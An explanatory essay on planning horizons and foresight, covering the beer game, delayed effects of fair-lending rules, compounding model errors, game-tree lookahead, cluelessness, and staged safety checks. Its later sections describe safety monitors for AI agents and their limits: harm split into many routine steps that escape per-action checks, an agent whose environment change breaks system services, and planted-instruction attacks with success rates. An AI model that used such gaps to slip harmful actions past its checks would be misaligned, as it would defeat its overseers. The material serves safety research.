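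Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, customers order beer from the retailer, who ships it from stock and orders more from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Orders and shipments take time, so beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1. The team wants the lowest total cost, but its members aren't allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

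Customers order four cases a week at first. In week 5 they start ordering eight, and they order eight every week from then on. That is the only disturbance in the whole game. (Sterman told players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock for the ending.)

Players ran short, ordered heavily, and then had too much beer. Their backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases, usually between weeks 20 and 25, and their stocks peaked about five weeks later at an average of 40. The swings grew along the supply chain. Customers had raised their weekly orders by four cases, but factory orders rose seven times as much, from four cases a week to an average peak of 32.

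On average, teams spent ten times as much as Sterman's benchmark. The benchmark came from a computer that followed a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and had no more information than the players, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. The true minimum cost could only be lower than the benchmark.

Sterman then fitted the same kind of rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

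If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. α is the share of the shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player with β = 1 counts every case on its way, while a player with β = 0 ignores each order until it arrives and so keeps ordering more beer to cover the same shortage.

The best value of β was 1, but the players averaged 0.34. Only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of their outstanding orders into account. With each player's own values filled in, the rule explained on average 71% of the variation in orders.

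Suppose a factory is 30 cases short, new beer takes three weeks to arrive, and each week the factory orders two-thirds of the shortage on top of what it needs to replace the beer it ships. If it forgets the beer already on order (β = 0), it orders 20 cases in each of the three weeks, or 60 cases to fill a gap of 30. If it counts all the beer on order (β = 1), it orders 20, then about 7, then about 2, for a total of 29.

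One of Sterman's real factory managers played almost exactly like the first of these, trying to make up 65% of the shortage each week and ignoring everything already on order. Weekly orders reached 50 cases, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock that it struggled to get rid of. Another factory manager, who counted all outstanding orders, had a customer whose orders varied even more, but placed orders that varied less than the ones coming in.

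In Merton's terms, the players were mostly not attending. They had ordered the beer themselves and written the orders on a record sheet in front of them. Their predictive horizon was too short to include even the basic consequence that beer ordered last week will arrive.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, came close to the ideal test by letting every player know the probability distribution of customer demand. The growing swings still appeared. The test was imperfect because each player still had to guess what the others would do, and a sensible person might order extra beer to protect against a partner's mistakes.

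When asked after the game to sketch what customers had ordered, most players drew demand rising to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. Some refused to believe the true figures. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the trouble, and many thought that better forecasts of demand would have prevented it. Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast won't help a manager who ignores the beer already on order. Because of the delay between an order and its effect, the harm seemed to come from outside, so the players learned little from it.

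People can still learn, and Gonzalez and Lebiere report evidence that players of the beer game improve with experience. But a government that has drained an aquifer can't start over the same afternoon, as a player can.

Sterman was careful in applying his results to actual companies. He kept only 11 of the 48 games he had records for, because the others had too many bookkeeping errors. This probably makes performance look slightly better than it was, since the games with the worst performance tended to have the worst records. He also showed that American production from 1947 to 1987 had similar swings, which increased in size from retail sales back to raw materials. This pattern fits his account but could have other causes.

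He doubted that individual managers lose track of what they have ordered, the way players in his game did. He thought the trouble in a real market more likely came from many competing firms investing at once, without knowing how much the others had on the way. Either problem can cause a similar boom and bust, so seeing that pattern in an industry doesn't tell us which remedy it needs.

### Equal lending and falling credit scores

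Tanaland's players and Sterman's brewers made decisions week by week or year by year. A policy can also be short-sighted by design, if its rules for what to do now ignore what happens next. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studied this in rules meant to make lending fair.

In their model, a bank sees each applicant's credit score and decides whether to lend. A borrower who repays gains score, and one who defaults loses it. Applicants belong to two groups, and one group has lower scores. The question is what happens to the average score in that group after a single round of lending, under three policies:

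- The bank simply maximises profit.
- It maximises profit but has to lend to the same proportion of each group, a rule known as demographic parity.
- It maximises profit but has to lend to the same proportion of those in each group who would repay, a rule known as equal opportunity.

Liu and colleagues set the gain from repaying at 75 points and the loss from defaulting at 150. If p is the chance that a borrower repays, a loan changes that borrower's score on average by

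75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan helps the borrower on average only when p, the probability of repayment, is above 2/3. A bank that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default makes 5p − 4 on average, so it profits only when p is above 0.8. A rule that makes the bank lend more can do some good when p is between 2/3 and 0.8, where loans help the borrower but lose the bank money. Below 2/3, an additional loan hurts both of them on average.

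The group's average falls only once the losses from such loans outweigh the other borrowers' gains. The change in the average is the share of people at each score, times their chance of getting a loan, times the average change a loan brings them, added up over all scores. Here is an invented group of 100 people, with the bank lending to the safest borrowers first.

| Chance of repaying | People | Average change per loan | Share of group with loans so far | Change in group average |
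| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | +52.5 | 10% | +5.25 |
| 0.7 | 10 | +7.5 | 20% | +6.0 |
| 0.6 | 20 | −15 | 40% | +3.0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −37.5 | 60% | −4.5 |
| 0.4 | 40 | −60 | 100% | −28.5 |

Without any rule, the bank lends to 10% of the group and the average rises by 5.25 points. Lending to 20% would be best for the group. At 40% the group still gains, but less than it would have without a rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 48% the average does not change. Above 48% it falls, which they call active harm.

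Under demographic parity, the bank must lend to the same share of both groups, so how far it goes along this table depends on the other group. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in that other group have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the remaining 40 have a 0.7 chance. The bank would like to lend to 60% of them. If the disadvantaged group makes up less than a quarter of all applicants, the bank's losses on that group are small compared with the profit it would give up by lending less to the other, so it lends to 60% of both groups and the disadvantaged group's average falls by 4.5. If the disadvantaged group makes up between a quarter and a third of applicants, the bank lends to 40% of both groups. If it makes up between a third and a half, the bank lends to 20%, and the disadvantaged group's average ends up higher than it would have been without the rule.

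So the same rule can help or harm a group depending only on the group's size. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that both fairness rules can raise the group's average, leave it unchanged or lower it. Pure profit-seeking never lowers the average if the bank is more cautious than borrowers should be for their own sake, as it is here. Equal opportunity is often less harmful than demographic parity, but in some cases only equal opportunity does harm. It can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

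They then used 301,536 real credit scores from 2003 and the default rates of white and black Americans at each score. Black people made up 18% of the modelled population. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score, but equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking did not. When the bank lost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered it. Left to itself, that bank would lend only when the chance of repayment was above about 0.91.

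In the model, the harm comes from overlooking available information. The bank knows everyone's chance of repaying, and anyone could work out the change in scores with a short calculation, but the fairness rules don't include it. If a regulator requires equal lending rates because equal treatment seems right in itself, Merton's "basic values" describes the oversight quite well. Outside the model, information is also missing, since nobody knows exactly how a default affects a borrower's future. Liu and colleagues argue that without a careful model of delayed outcomes, nobody can foresee what a fairness rule will do.

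The test on credit data used real scores and payment histories, but no bank applied the rules, and the researchers chose the 75 points, the 150 points and the bank's losses themselves. Their model assumes that a refusal has no effect on an applicant's score, and it leaves out what people do with the money. A car loan may let somebody get to a job, which may be worth a drop in credit score. Fairness rules are also less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how reliable a group is, as may well happen with groups it has treated badly. The study is a good reason to check what a fairness rule leads to, but not to give up on such rules altogether.

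Liu and colleagues also suggest that the bank aim directly for the outcome by raising the group's average score as far as it can within a limit on lost profit. In the invented example, the bank would lend to 20% of the group and give up 5 units of profit for every 100 people in the group. This only works if the bank's predictions about scores are good.

### What happens over many rounds

Later research has looked further ahead than one round of lending. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) adds applicants' reactions. In its model, a loan makes an applicant wealthier if they repay it, and people in each group decide whether to apply partly based on the decisions they have seen so far. The lender's decisions therefore affect who applies later, and a lender that wants the highest discounted profit has to consider where this process will settle. The paper relies on simulation because measuring long-term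 harm in real life would require a lender to use rules it expected to fail on real people, which is unethical and would conflict with fair-lending regulations.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a further difficulty. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. This is ignorance in Merton's sense, but the lender's own decisions cause it, and waiting longer doesn't fix it. In a simulation with credit scores from 1 to 10, existing learning algorithms designed to be fair did no better than an ordinary one at reducing unfairness across the whole population. A new method that corrected for the missing information was as fair as a comparison system given everyone's outcomes, and it earned more.

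An earlier proposal, *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), accounts for later effects during training. The designer sets limits on the delayed harm a decision system may cause, and the algorithm looks for the most accurate system within those limits. Training requires data on how an existing system later affected each person, so someone must already have used a system on those people and waited to measure the results.

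## When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

The agent with the wells needed only a longer horizon to make the right choice, because its model of both wells was exact. Most planners must learn their models from limited data. A longer horizon lets them consider more of the future, but it also makes their decisions depend on more predictions that may be wrong. Past a certain point, the errors in those predictions harm decisions more than the extra foresight helps.

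### Compounding errors

A planner looks several steps ahead by predicting the next state, predicting the following state from that prediction, and so on. An error at any step carries over into later ones. If each step has a 0.95 probability of being correct, independently of the others, the probability that all H steps are correct is 0.95 to the power of H.

| Chance that one step is right | 5 steps all right | 7 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
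| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 77% | 70% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 93% | 82% | 61% |

The agent with the wells had to look seven years ahead. If each of its yearly forecasts had a 95% chance of being right, it would get all seven right only 70% of the time. To make a 20-step forecast as reliable as a 5-step one, a planner has to cut its error per step from 5% to about 1.3%.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. Some fade: a model that slightly overestimates a room's starting temperature can still correctly predict that the room will cool to the temperature outside. Others grow, as when a billiard ball that is a millimetre off course misses the next ball entirely. A wrong prediction can also take the model into situations its data never covered, where its later predictions are even worse.

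An error only does damage if it changes which plan looks best. If a planner misjudges each plan's total by at most ε, the plan it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one, since it may score the best plan ε too low and a worse one ε too high. But choosing the highest score among many plans favours those the planner overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each worth 10 points, and each score is independently equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 too low. It will almost certainly pick a plan that it scores at 12. Longer plans leave room for larger errors, so the plan that looks best at a long horizon may be the one the model overestimates most.

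### How the best horizon depends on the data

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent with a learned model can do better by planning with a smaller discount factor than the one in its goal. The goal's discount factor, γ_eval, sets how much later rewards count in scoring the agent's results. The agent plans with a separate discount factor, γ, so lowering γ makes it plan less far ahead without changing its goal.

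A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent's loss is the gap between the best possible policy's score and the score of the policy it works out from its model. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and has tried every action n times in every state to learn where it leads. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its loss from any starting state is at most

R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

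R_max is the largest reward available in one step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that would be best at this γ under at least one possible rule for how actions change states.

The bound is easier to read in terms of effective horizons. If h is 1/(1 − γ), h_eval is 1/(1 − γ_eval) and L is the logarithm, it becomes

R_max × (h_eval − h) + R_max × 2h² × √(L/2n)

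The h_eval − h term is the loss from ignoring the future. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it is 100 − 10 = 90 times the largest reward, and it falls to zero when γ reaches γ_eval. The h² term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as the agent collects data.

If L stayed fixed, the total would be lowest at h = ¼√(2n/L), so doubling the best horizon would take four times as much data. It takes somewhat more because L grows with γ. At γ = 0, the agent takes the largest immediate reward in every state, so only one policy can be best (barring ties), and limited data can't make the agent choose the wrong one. With γ close to 1, almost any policy could be best. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could then be best. With a small dataset, the wrong one can easily look best by chance,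 much as an elaborate curve can fit noise when there are too few data points.

The bound gives the direction of the effect but not a usable value for γ. For that ten-state problem with δ = 0.05, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of ten steps only after the agent has tried each action in each state about 11,000 times.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect on 1,000 random problems of this size, with γ_eval = 0.99 and between 2 and 20 samples of each action in each state. As γ rose, the agent's real performance improved at first and then got worse, and the best γ was higher when the agent had more data. But a higher γ always looked better when judged by the agent's own model, so the agent couldn't have told from its model alone that it was looking too far ahead.

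*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) restates the bound with slightly different constants and extends it to an agent that faces a series of related tasks. For each new task, the agent's model combines data from that task with an average from earlier tasks. The average gets more weight when the tasks are alike and the new data is scarce. The model therefore improves from task to task, even with only a few samples from each, and the agent can gradually lengthen its horizon.

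How much an agent loses by ignoring the future also depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* looks for features that keep this loss small when the model is accurate. One is how much the choice of action affects which state comes next. If the choice has no effect on the next state, the agent loses nothing by planning with γ = 0. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) gives the example of a recommender system whose future results don't depend on what it recommends now. The wells are at the other extreme, because one decision permanently determines the village's water supply.

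Lefebvre and Durand measure losses against the Blackwell discount factor, the value of γ above which further increases no longer change the best policy. For the two wells, it is about 0.795. An agent with γ = 0.8 already drills the shallow well, so raising γ to 0.99 would not improve its choice and would expose it to more of its model's errors.

They then consider agents that can't observe the full state and have to infer it from what they have seen so far. They conclude only that a shorter horizon "might be beneficial, especially under partial observability". One explanation is that the value of a history is an average over the states that fit it, so histories tend to differ less in value than states do. The agent then gains less from a long horizon, but it could still harm a person it can't see.

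### Setting the horizon state by state

A model can be more accurate in some states than in others. A robot's model may predict the motion of its own arm very well but not what happens when the arm hits a box. A single horizon is then too short for some states and too long for others.

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to choose a horizon for each state. The agent compares each state its model predicted with the state that actually followed, and treats the difference as a reward. It can then learn how much model error lies ahead of each state the same way it learns how much reward lies ahead.

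The agent estimates the value of a state at every horizon from zero up to a maximum, then takes a weighted average of the estimates. A horizon with expected error e gets a weight proportional to exp(−e/τ), where τ sets how strongly errors count. For example, with a maximum of three steps and no model error, the four estimates (for zero to three steps) have equal weight, and the average horizon is 1.5. If the expected errors are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and τ is 1, the weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the average horizon drops to 0.5. Where the model is very inaccurate, the agent doesn't use it and relies on values learned directly from experience.

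Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of four rooms and a model that is perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. An agent with a fixed horizon failed to learn because of the model's large errors. An agent that adapted its horizon planned further ahead in the three rooms where the model was accurate than in the fourth, and did better than both the fixed-horizon agent and an agent without a model.

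The method learns about the model's errors only in places the agent has already been, so the agent has no record of how badly its model does when it tries something for the first time. Where the model is poor, the method makes the agent look less far ahead, which improves its estimates of reward but doesn't make it more careful. Making the agent stop, or spend more computation on a risky action, requires a separate rule.

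### Measurements from 2026

Battery owners make money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive, which requires price forecasts. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026), de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues simulated this trading with replanning, varying the battery, prices, forecast errors and horizon. Greater forecast uncertainty shortened the most profitable horizon for every type of battery. The effect matters less for fast batteries, which can charge and discharge before the forecast becomes unreliable. Slower storage, such as hydrogen, requires planning further ahead and so depends more on unreliable forecasts. Most of the data was synthetic, but the main trends also appeared with real market prices.

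*HaM-World* (2026) tests different planning horizons in a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. The planner normally looks six steps ahead and replans after every action. The experiment varies only the number of steps, using the same trained model, on four simulated control tasks.

| Task | Score at H = 6 | Best score (and its H) | Score at H = 20 | Change from H = 6 to 20 |
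| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | +5% |
| Make a two-legged "cheetah" run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | −9% |
| Move an arm to a target | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | −16% |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | −86% |

Looking 20 steps ahead lowered the score on three of the four tasks and took more than three times as much computing time on all of them. The score on the pole task was still higher at 20 steps than at 6, although the prediction error was more than nine times as large at step 20 as at step 3. By step 20 the error was larger in the arm task than in the finger task, yet the score fell far more on the finger task. So the amount of error doesn't by itself determine how much a longer horizon lowers the score.

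The researchers tested only their own planner, on fixed versions of the model from three training runs per task. A rival model, TD-MPC2, had larger errors at first, but they hardly grew, and by step 20 it was more accurate on all four tasks. The researchers didn't test whether TD-MPC2 could plan further ahead. Their own planner considered the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, so some of the loss at 20 steps may come from considering too few of the much larger set of possible plans.

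Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a case in which a more accurate model didn't solve the problem. He rebuilt LeWorldModel, another learned world model, and tested it on a simple task in which a dot has to reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. The goals were positions that a recorded run had reached 25 or 100 frames after the starting position. He compared his early version, the original developers' released version and his corrected version. The error column below gives each model's one-step prediction error as a fraction of the error from assuming nothing moves.

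| Model | One-step error | Near goals reached (50 steps allowed) | Far goals reached (50 steps) | Far goals reached (150 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Models with better one-step prediction were more successful on near goals, but the least accurate model was much better than the others at reaching far ones. With 50 steps, the two more accurate models overshot the far goals and so ended up further from them on average than random actions did. Singh suggests that an accurate model may make the planner commit to very large movements, but he hasn't tested this.

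Singh is frank about other weaknesses. Each version comes from a single training run, and each percentage from 50 attempts. The two models that overshot also receive three frames of the scene at a time, while the early version receives one, and this may be the real cause. A 39-point difference that he had planned in advance to test for appeared with one version of the model but not with another. The far goals were also unusual, because only recordings that ran until the time limit were long enough to supply one, and in nearly all of those the program that made the recording had failed to reach its own target. Singh varied the distance to the goal but not how far ahead the planner looked. His result is a good reason not to judge a planner's long-range ability by its one-step accuracy, but it doesn't establish that accuracy does harm.

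### Deeper search in game trees

Game programs can have a similar problem even when their model of the rules is perfect. Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that in some games, searching deeper makes a program's decisions steadily worse. Researchers call this lookahead pathology. It comes from small errors in how the program scores the positions where its search stops, whereas Berliner's horizon effect depends on the program missing a threat just past the end of its search.

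Suppose every position offers two moves, and one player must eventually win. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Otherwise it is lost. Suppose also that outcomes at the bottom of the tree are independent, and that 61.8% of positions there are won for the player to move (the only share that stays the same at every level). The program misjudges 10% of the positions it scores, however deep they are.

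| Levels searched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions misjudged | 10% | 11.7% | 14.1% | 16.0% | 19.3% |

To recognise a lost position, the program must judge both moves correctly, so its chance of error nearly doubles. In a won position with only one good move, misjudging that move usually makes the program miss the win. The errors don't average out, because the program passes the best or worst score up the tree instead of the mean.

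Chess differs from this example in ways that usually prevent the problem. Positions one move apart share almost all their pieces, and a player who is winning usually has several moves that keep the advantage. Nau (1982) compared two nearly identical board games and found the pathology in the one where outcomes were independent, but not in the one where neighbouring positions tended to have similar outcomes. Judea Pearl (1983) pointed out that real games also have early endings, such as a quick checkmate, which a program can score without error, and that a deeper search finds more of them. He also showed that the pathology disappears if the program's scoring improves fast enough as positions near the end.

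Looking further ahead can still make decisions worse in real games. In 2010 Nau and colleagues reported finding such cases in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. But on the whole, deeper search has made chess programs much stronger.

### Effects beyond any horizon

Most of these results measure lost reward, revenue or games, not harm to others. The horizon that earns an agent the most reward may still be too short to protect people whose interests the reward doesn't include. But the results do show that a well-meaning agent can't simply extend its horizon until it foresees every effect, so it has to decide how to handle the effects it won't foresee.

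An action's long-term effects may be enormous. Drilling a well, for example, changes where people walk each morning, whom they meet and when they conceive children. After a few generations, the people alive are different from those who would otherwise have existed, and one of them may be a great doctor or a tyrant.

One argument for ignoring such effects is that they cancel out. Compare two actions, a and b, where E is any distant effect and V(E) is its value. The expected difference between the actions is

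foreseeable difference + Σ [P(E | a) − P(E | b)] × V(E)

If the agent has no more reason to expect a tyrant from drilling than from not drilling, the two probabilities are equal and that term is zero. If the same is true of every distant effect, the agent can decide on the foreseeable difference alone.

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) disputes the argument that distant effects cancel out, as part of a case against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman out of compassion, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman objects that only our expectations of distant effects cancel, not the effects themselves, and that even this requires treating two possibilities as equally likely because we know nothing about either, which is a disputed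 principle. If a well brings a foreseeable benefit of 1, and its distant effects are equally likely to be worth +1,000 or −1,000, drilling has an expected value of 1 but makes things worse half the time. Lenman thinks the foreseeable benefit is then a very feeble reason to act. He compares it to choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings because one of them would break a dog's leg.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts that we can't know which action will turn out best, but replies that an agent can still ask which is better in expectation. She defends treating the possibilities as equally likely for effects like the bandit's. For any story in which sparing the woman leads to a tyrant, there is an equally plausible one in which killing her does. A foreseeable benefit of 1 is small beside what is at stake, but it decides the choice because nothing else favours either action.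 I find this convincing for effects of this kind, since an agent that rejected it would have no reason to prefer any action to any other.

Greaves thinks cases are harder when an agent has some reason to expect distant effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness and treats it as an unsolved problem. Her main example is aid that saves lives, which may also change the size of the population, for better or worse. A well can present the same problem. A reliable water supply may make a village richer and keep its children in school, or it may lead herders to keep more cattle than the pasture can support, as in Dörner's Moro simulation. These possibilities are not symmetrical, so an agent can't assume that they cancel out. Even if it leaves the tyrant out of its calculation, it still has to estimate the risk of overgrazing, however poorly.

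## Deciding which actions need a longer look

An agent with limited computing power can't examine every action closely. It has to decide which actions, such as dropping a refrigerator out of a window, need a longer look. That decision must take little computation, or it will use up the computing power it was meant to save.

### Checking in layers

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should use much less foresight to invent a plan than to check it. His procedure has three steps:

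1. While inventing a plan, the AI relies on cheap rules that each consider only a small part of it. This lets the AI run through many alternatives.
2. Once it has a complete plan, it looks for signs that an action could have large, irreversible consequences, such as a heavy object and a high window. At this step it only recognises features and doesn't predict what will happen.
3. If it finds such signs, it projects the consequences much further to see whether they would be disastrous.

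Suppose the AI considers 200 ways to clear the kitchen. Applying the quick rules to one plan takes 0.01 units of compute, and a full projection takes 1 unit. Projecting every plan would take 200 units. Applying the quick rules to all of them and projecting only the top-ranked plan takes 3.

Yudkowsky called this an interim solution, because if the AI ignores a danger while planning, checking afterwards only partly fixes the problem. A planner that doesn't account for pedestrians ranks plans by speed. If the check rejects a plan that uses the window, the planner may next suggest one that uses the balcony, and each dangerous suggestion is another chance for the check to miss the danger. If the check has an independent 5% chance of missing each dangerous plan, it will more likely than not let at least one through in 14 suggestions. The check also can't supply a good plan that the planner didn't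 generate.

The second step worried him most. People recognise a risky action almost instantly, which he attributed to the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses working in parallel. He thought an AI running on 32 ordinary processors might be several orders of magnitude worse at this. That concern is now dated, since any current language model can tell that a refrigerator shouldn't go out of a window, but less obvious dangers are still a problem.

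### What a check is worth

Thinking about a plan is itself an action, with costs and benefits. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), where metareasoning means reasoning about how much to reason and about what. The value of a computation is

expected value of the action chosen after thinking − expected value of the action chosen without it − cost of thinking

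The agent should think further only if the net benefit of doing so is positive. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, lists two cases in which it isn't: when the agent loses more from the delay than it gains from the thinking, and when the result can't change what the agent does.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A check is always right and uses up 1 unit of value. Dropping the refrigerator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm of 100,000 units, so the expected loss is 100 units. An agent that would otherwise drop it should check first. Opening a bottle has an expected loss of 0.0001 units, so a check would use up 10,000 times as much value as it could save.

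The value of the check also depends on what the agent would do without it. If an empty kitchen is worth only 10, an agent that knows the expected loss is 100 won't drop the refrigerator without checking. A check is then worth about 9, because it nearly always shows that the drop is safe, and the agent can then gain the 10. If an empty kitchen is worth 0.5, the agent should neither check nor drop the refrigerator.

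Real checks miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. Suppose an empty kitchen is worth 500, and the check catches 90% of the dangerous drops but also stops 5% of the safe ones. It prevents an expected loss of 90 but forfeits about 25 through false alarms. Subtracting 1 for running the check leaves a net benefit of about 64, compared with 99 for a perfect check.

### Autonomic blindness

If the agent performs a million acts like opening the bottle, their combined expected loss is 100, as much as for the refrigerator, but none of them triggers a check. Yudkowsky called this autonomic blindness. In his example, an AI accidentally clears the fifth bit throughout its memory. It never decides to do this, but a million little decisions each clear a 64-kilobyte block. A rule that flags actions affecting a gigabyte of memory would catch the whole operation but none of its parts.

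The agent goes wrong by evaluating the acts one at a time, so a lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Checking each act separately would cost 1,000,000 to prevent a loss of 100, whereas checking them as a group would be worthwhile even at 50 times the cost of an ordinary check.

In the example the small losses add up, but small losses can also interact. In Dörner's Moro simulation, one more cow does almost no damage while there is plenty of grass. An agent that estimates the harm from each cow separately would get a total near zero until the pasture fails.

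Yudkowsky's preferred remedy was an AI that understands its own workings well enough that it can't take a large action without noticing. Until then, he suggested several stopgaps:

- Programmers could add processes that look for unexpected patterns among low-level decisions, perhaps by random sampling.
- The AI could automatically use a longer predictive horizon for certain types of action, although this might take a lot of computing power.
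- It could pass its real-world actions through a single channel, one after another, and inspect each consciously. He thought this might seriously hamper it.
- An AI with vastly more computing power could use a huge horizon for everything, however trivial.

Sampling can require checking only a few acts. If a tenth of the million acts belong to a harmful pattern, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The agent still has to recognise the pattern from a few acts that look harmless.

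He expected developers to solve this problem "almost automatically" before any AI could harm even one person, though he warned against relying on that. He thought a dangerous AI would have to be intelligent, and it wasn't clear to him how a large effect would get split into small actions. The second point is less reassuring now that software agents routinely break tasks into many small operations. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to share it. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. This is a milder version of the problem, because a check on the last step could still prevent the harm if it took the earlier steps into account.

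### How game programs choose where to search

Chess programs have long used easily computed signs to decide where to search deeper. In one method, quiescence search, the program follows captures past its normal depth before it scores a position, as the programs Berliner studied did. Some programs also follow checks. Suppose the last move within the normal depth is a queen taking a defended pawn. A program that stopped there would count a gain of 1 point. A program that searched one capture further would also count the loss of the queen, worth 9 points, for a net loss of 8.

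The programmers of Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, developed another method, called singular extensions, in the late 1980s. If one move is much better than every alternative, the program searches that move more deeply. For example, one reply may keep the game level while all the others lose a rook. If the program has misjudged that reply, the player has no good alternative, and the whole line is worth about 5 points less. If three replies are about equally good, misjudging one of them matters much less. The program therefore searches further where a mistake would do more damage, in line with the value of computation.

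These methods contributed to very strong programs, so selective foresight can work. But a program that extends only captures will miss a quiet threat, as in Berliner's example of the trapped bishop. Singular extensions can catch some quiet moves, but the program must first search the alternatives to discover that one move stands out. The signs that a move needs a longer look are also unusually easy to define in chess. The rules determine exactly which moves are captures, whereas nobody has a complete list of the actions that could injure a pedestrian.

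### Language-model agents that look before they act

When agents built on language models operate a computer, some of the damage they do appears late. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of the Python programming language to get a project running. The project works, but the change breaks system services that depended on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

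SafePred tries to prevent this by having a second language model predict what each proposed action will do. If the prediction breaks a safety rule, the agent gets an explanation and has to propose another action. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single model to write a forecast of the rest of the task, then use it to decide whether the agent is heading for harm. DreamGuard uses a small, fast network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has done.

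*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three setups: no forecasts, forecasts that agents could request, and a compulsory forecast that could block an action. The agents were four language models, tested on simulated office work and household tasks. The last row of the table shows the compulsory version.

| Study | What triggers a forecast | How far it looks | Effect on safety | Cost | False alarms or lost work |
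| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | every proposed action | the next screen, plus a general description of later effects | tasks done within the rules: 87% to 99% on desktop tasks, 54.8% to 97.6% under attack by planted instructions | 1.9 times the text processed, 3 times the time | 4.5% of safe steps flagged |
| Xiong and colleagues | every step | a summary of the rest of the task | successful attacks on long tasks: 84.2% to 7.5% | a written forecast and a verdict at each step | none measurable on one set of harmless tasks |
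| Lin and colleagues | every proposed action | the next state, with a score trained to rise some steps before a hazard | stops 96.3% of unsafe long runs before the first hazardous action | 25 milliseconds per check | 90.4% task performance in a live test |
| Zhao and colleagues | every eligible action | the next step, plus a summary of later risks | office safety score up 3 to 10 points; mixed results on household tasks | 6.3 times the text processed (office), 3.2 times (household) | office task completion down 0 to 8 points |

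None of these systems includes the second of Yudkowsky's three steps. They forecast the consequences of both opening the bottle and dropping the refrigerator, so most of them need a lot of compute. DreamGuard reduces the compute enough to run the forecast every time.

Only the optional forecasts tested by Zhao and colleagues let the agent decide which actions needed a longer look. The agents weren't good at this. They requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of office runs and in at most 16% of household runs, where one model never requested any. In the office runs, they usually changed their next action after a forecast, but only 0% to 20% of recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Their office safety scores ranged from 3.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher than without forecasts.

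### How much of the gain comes from foresight

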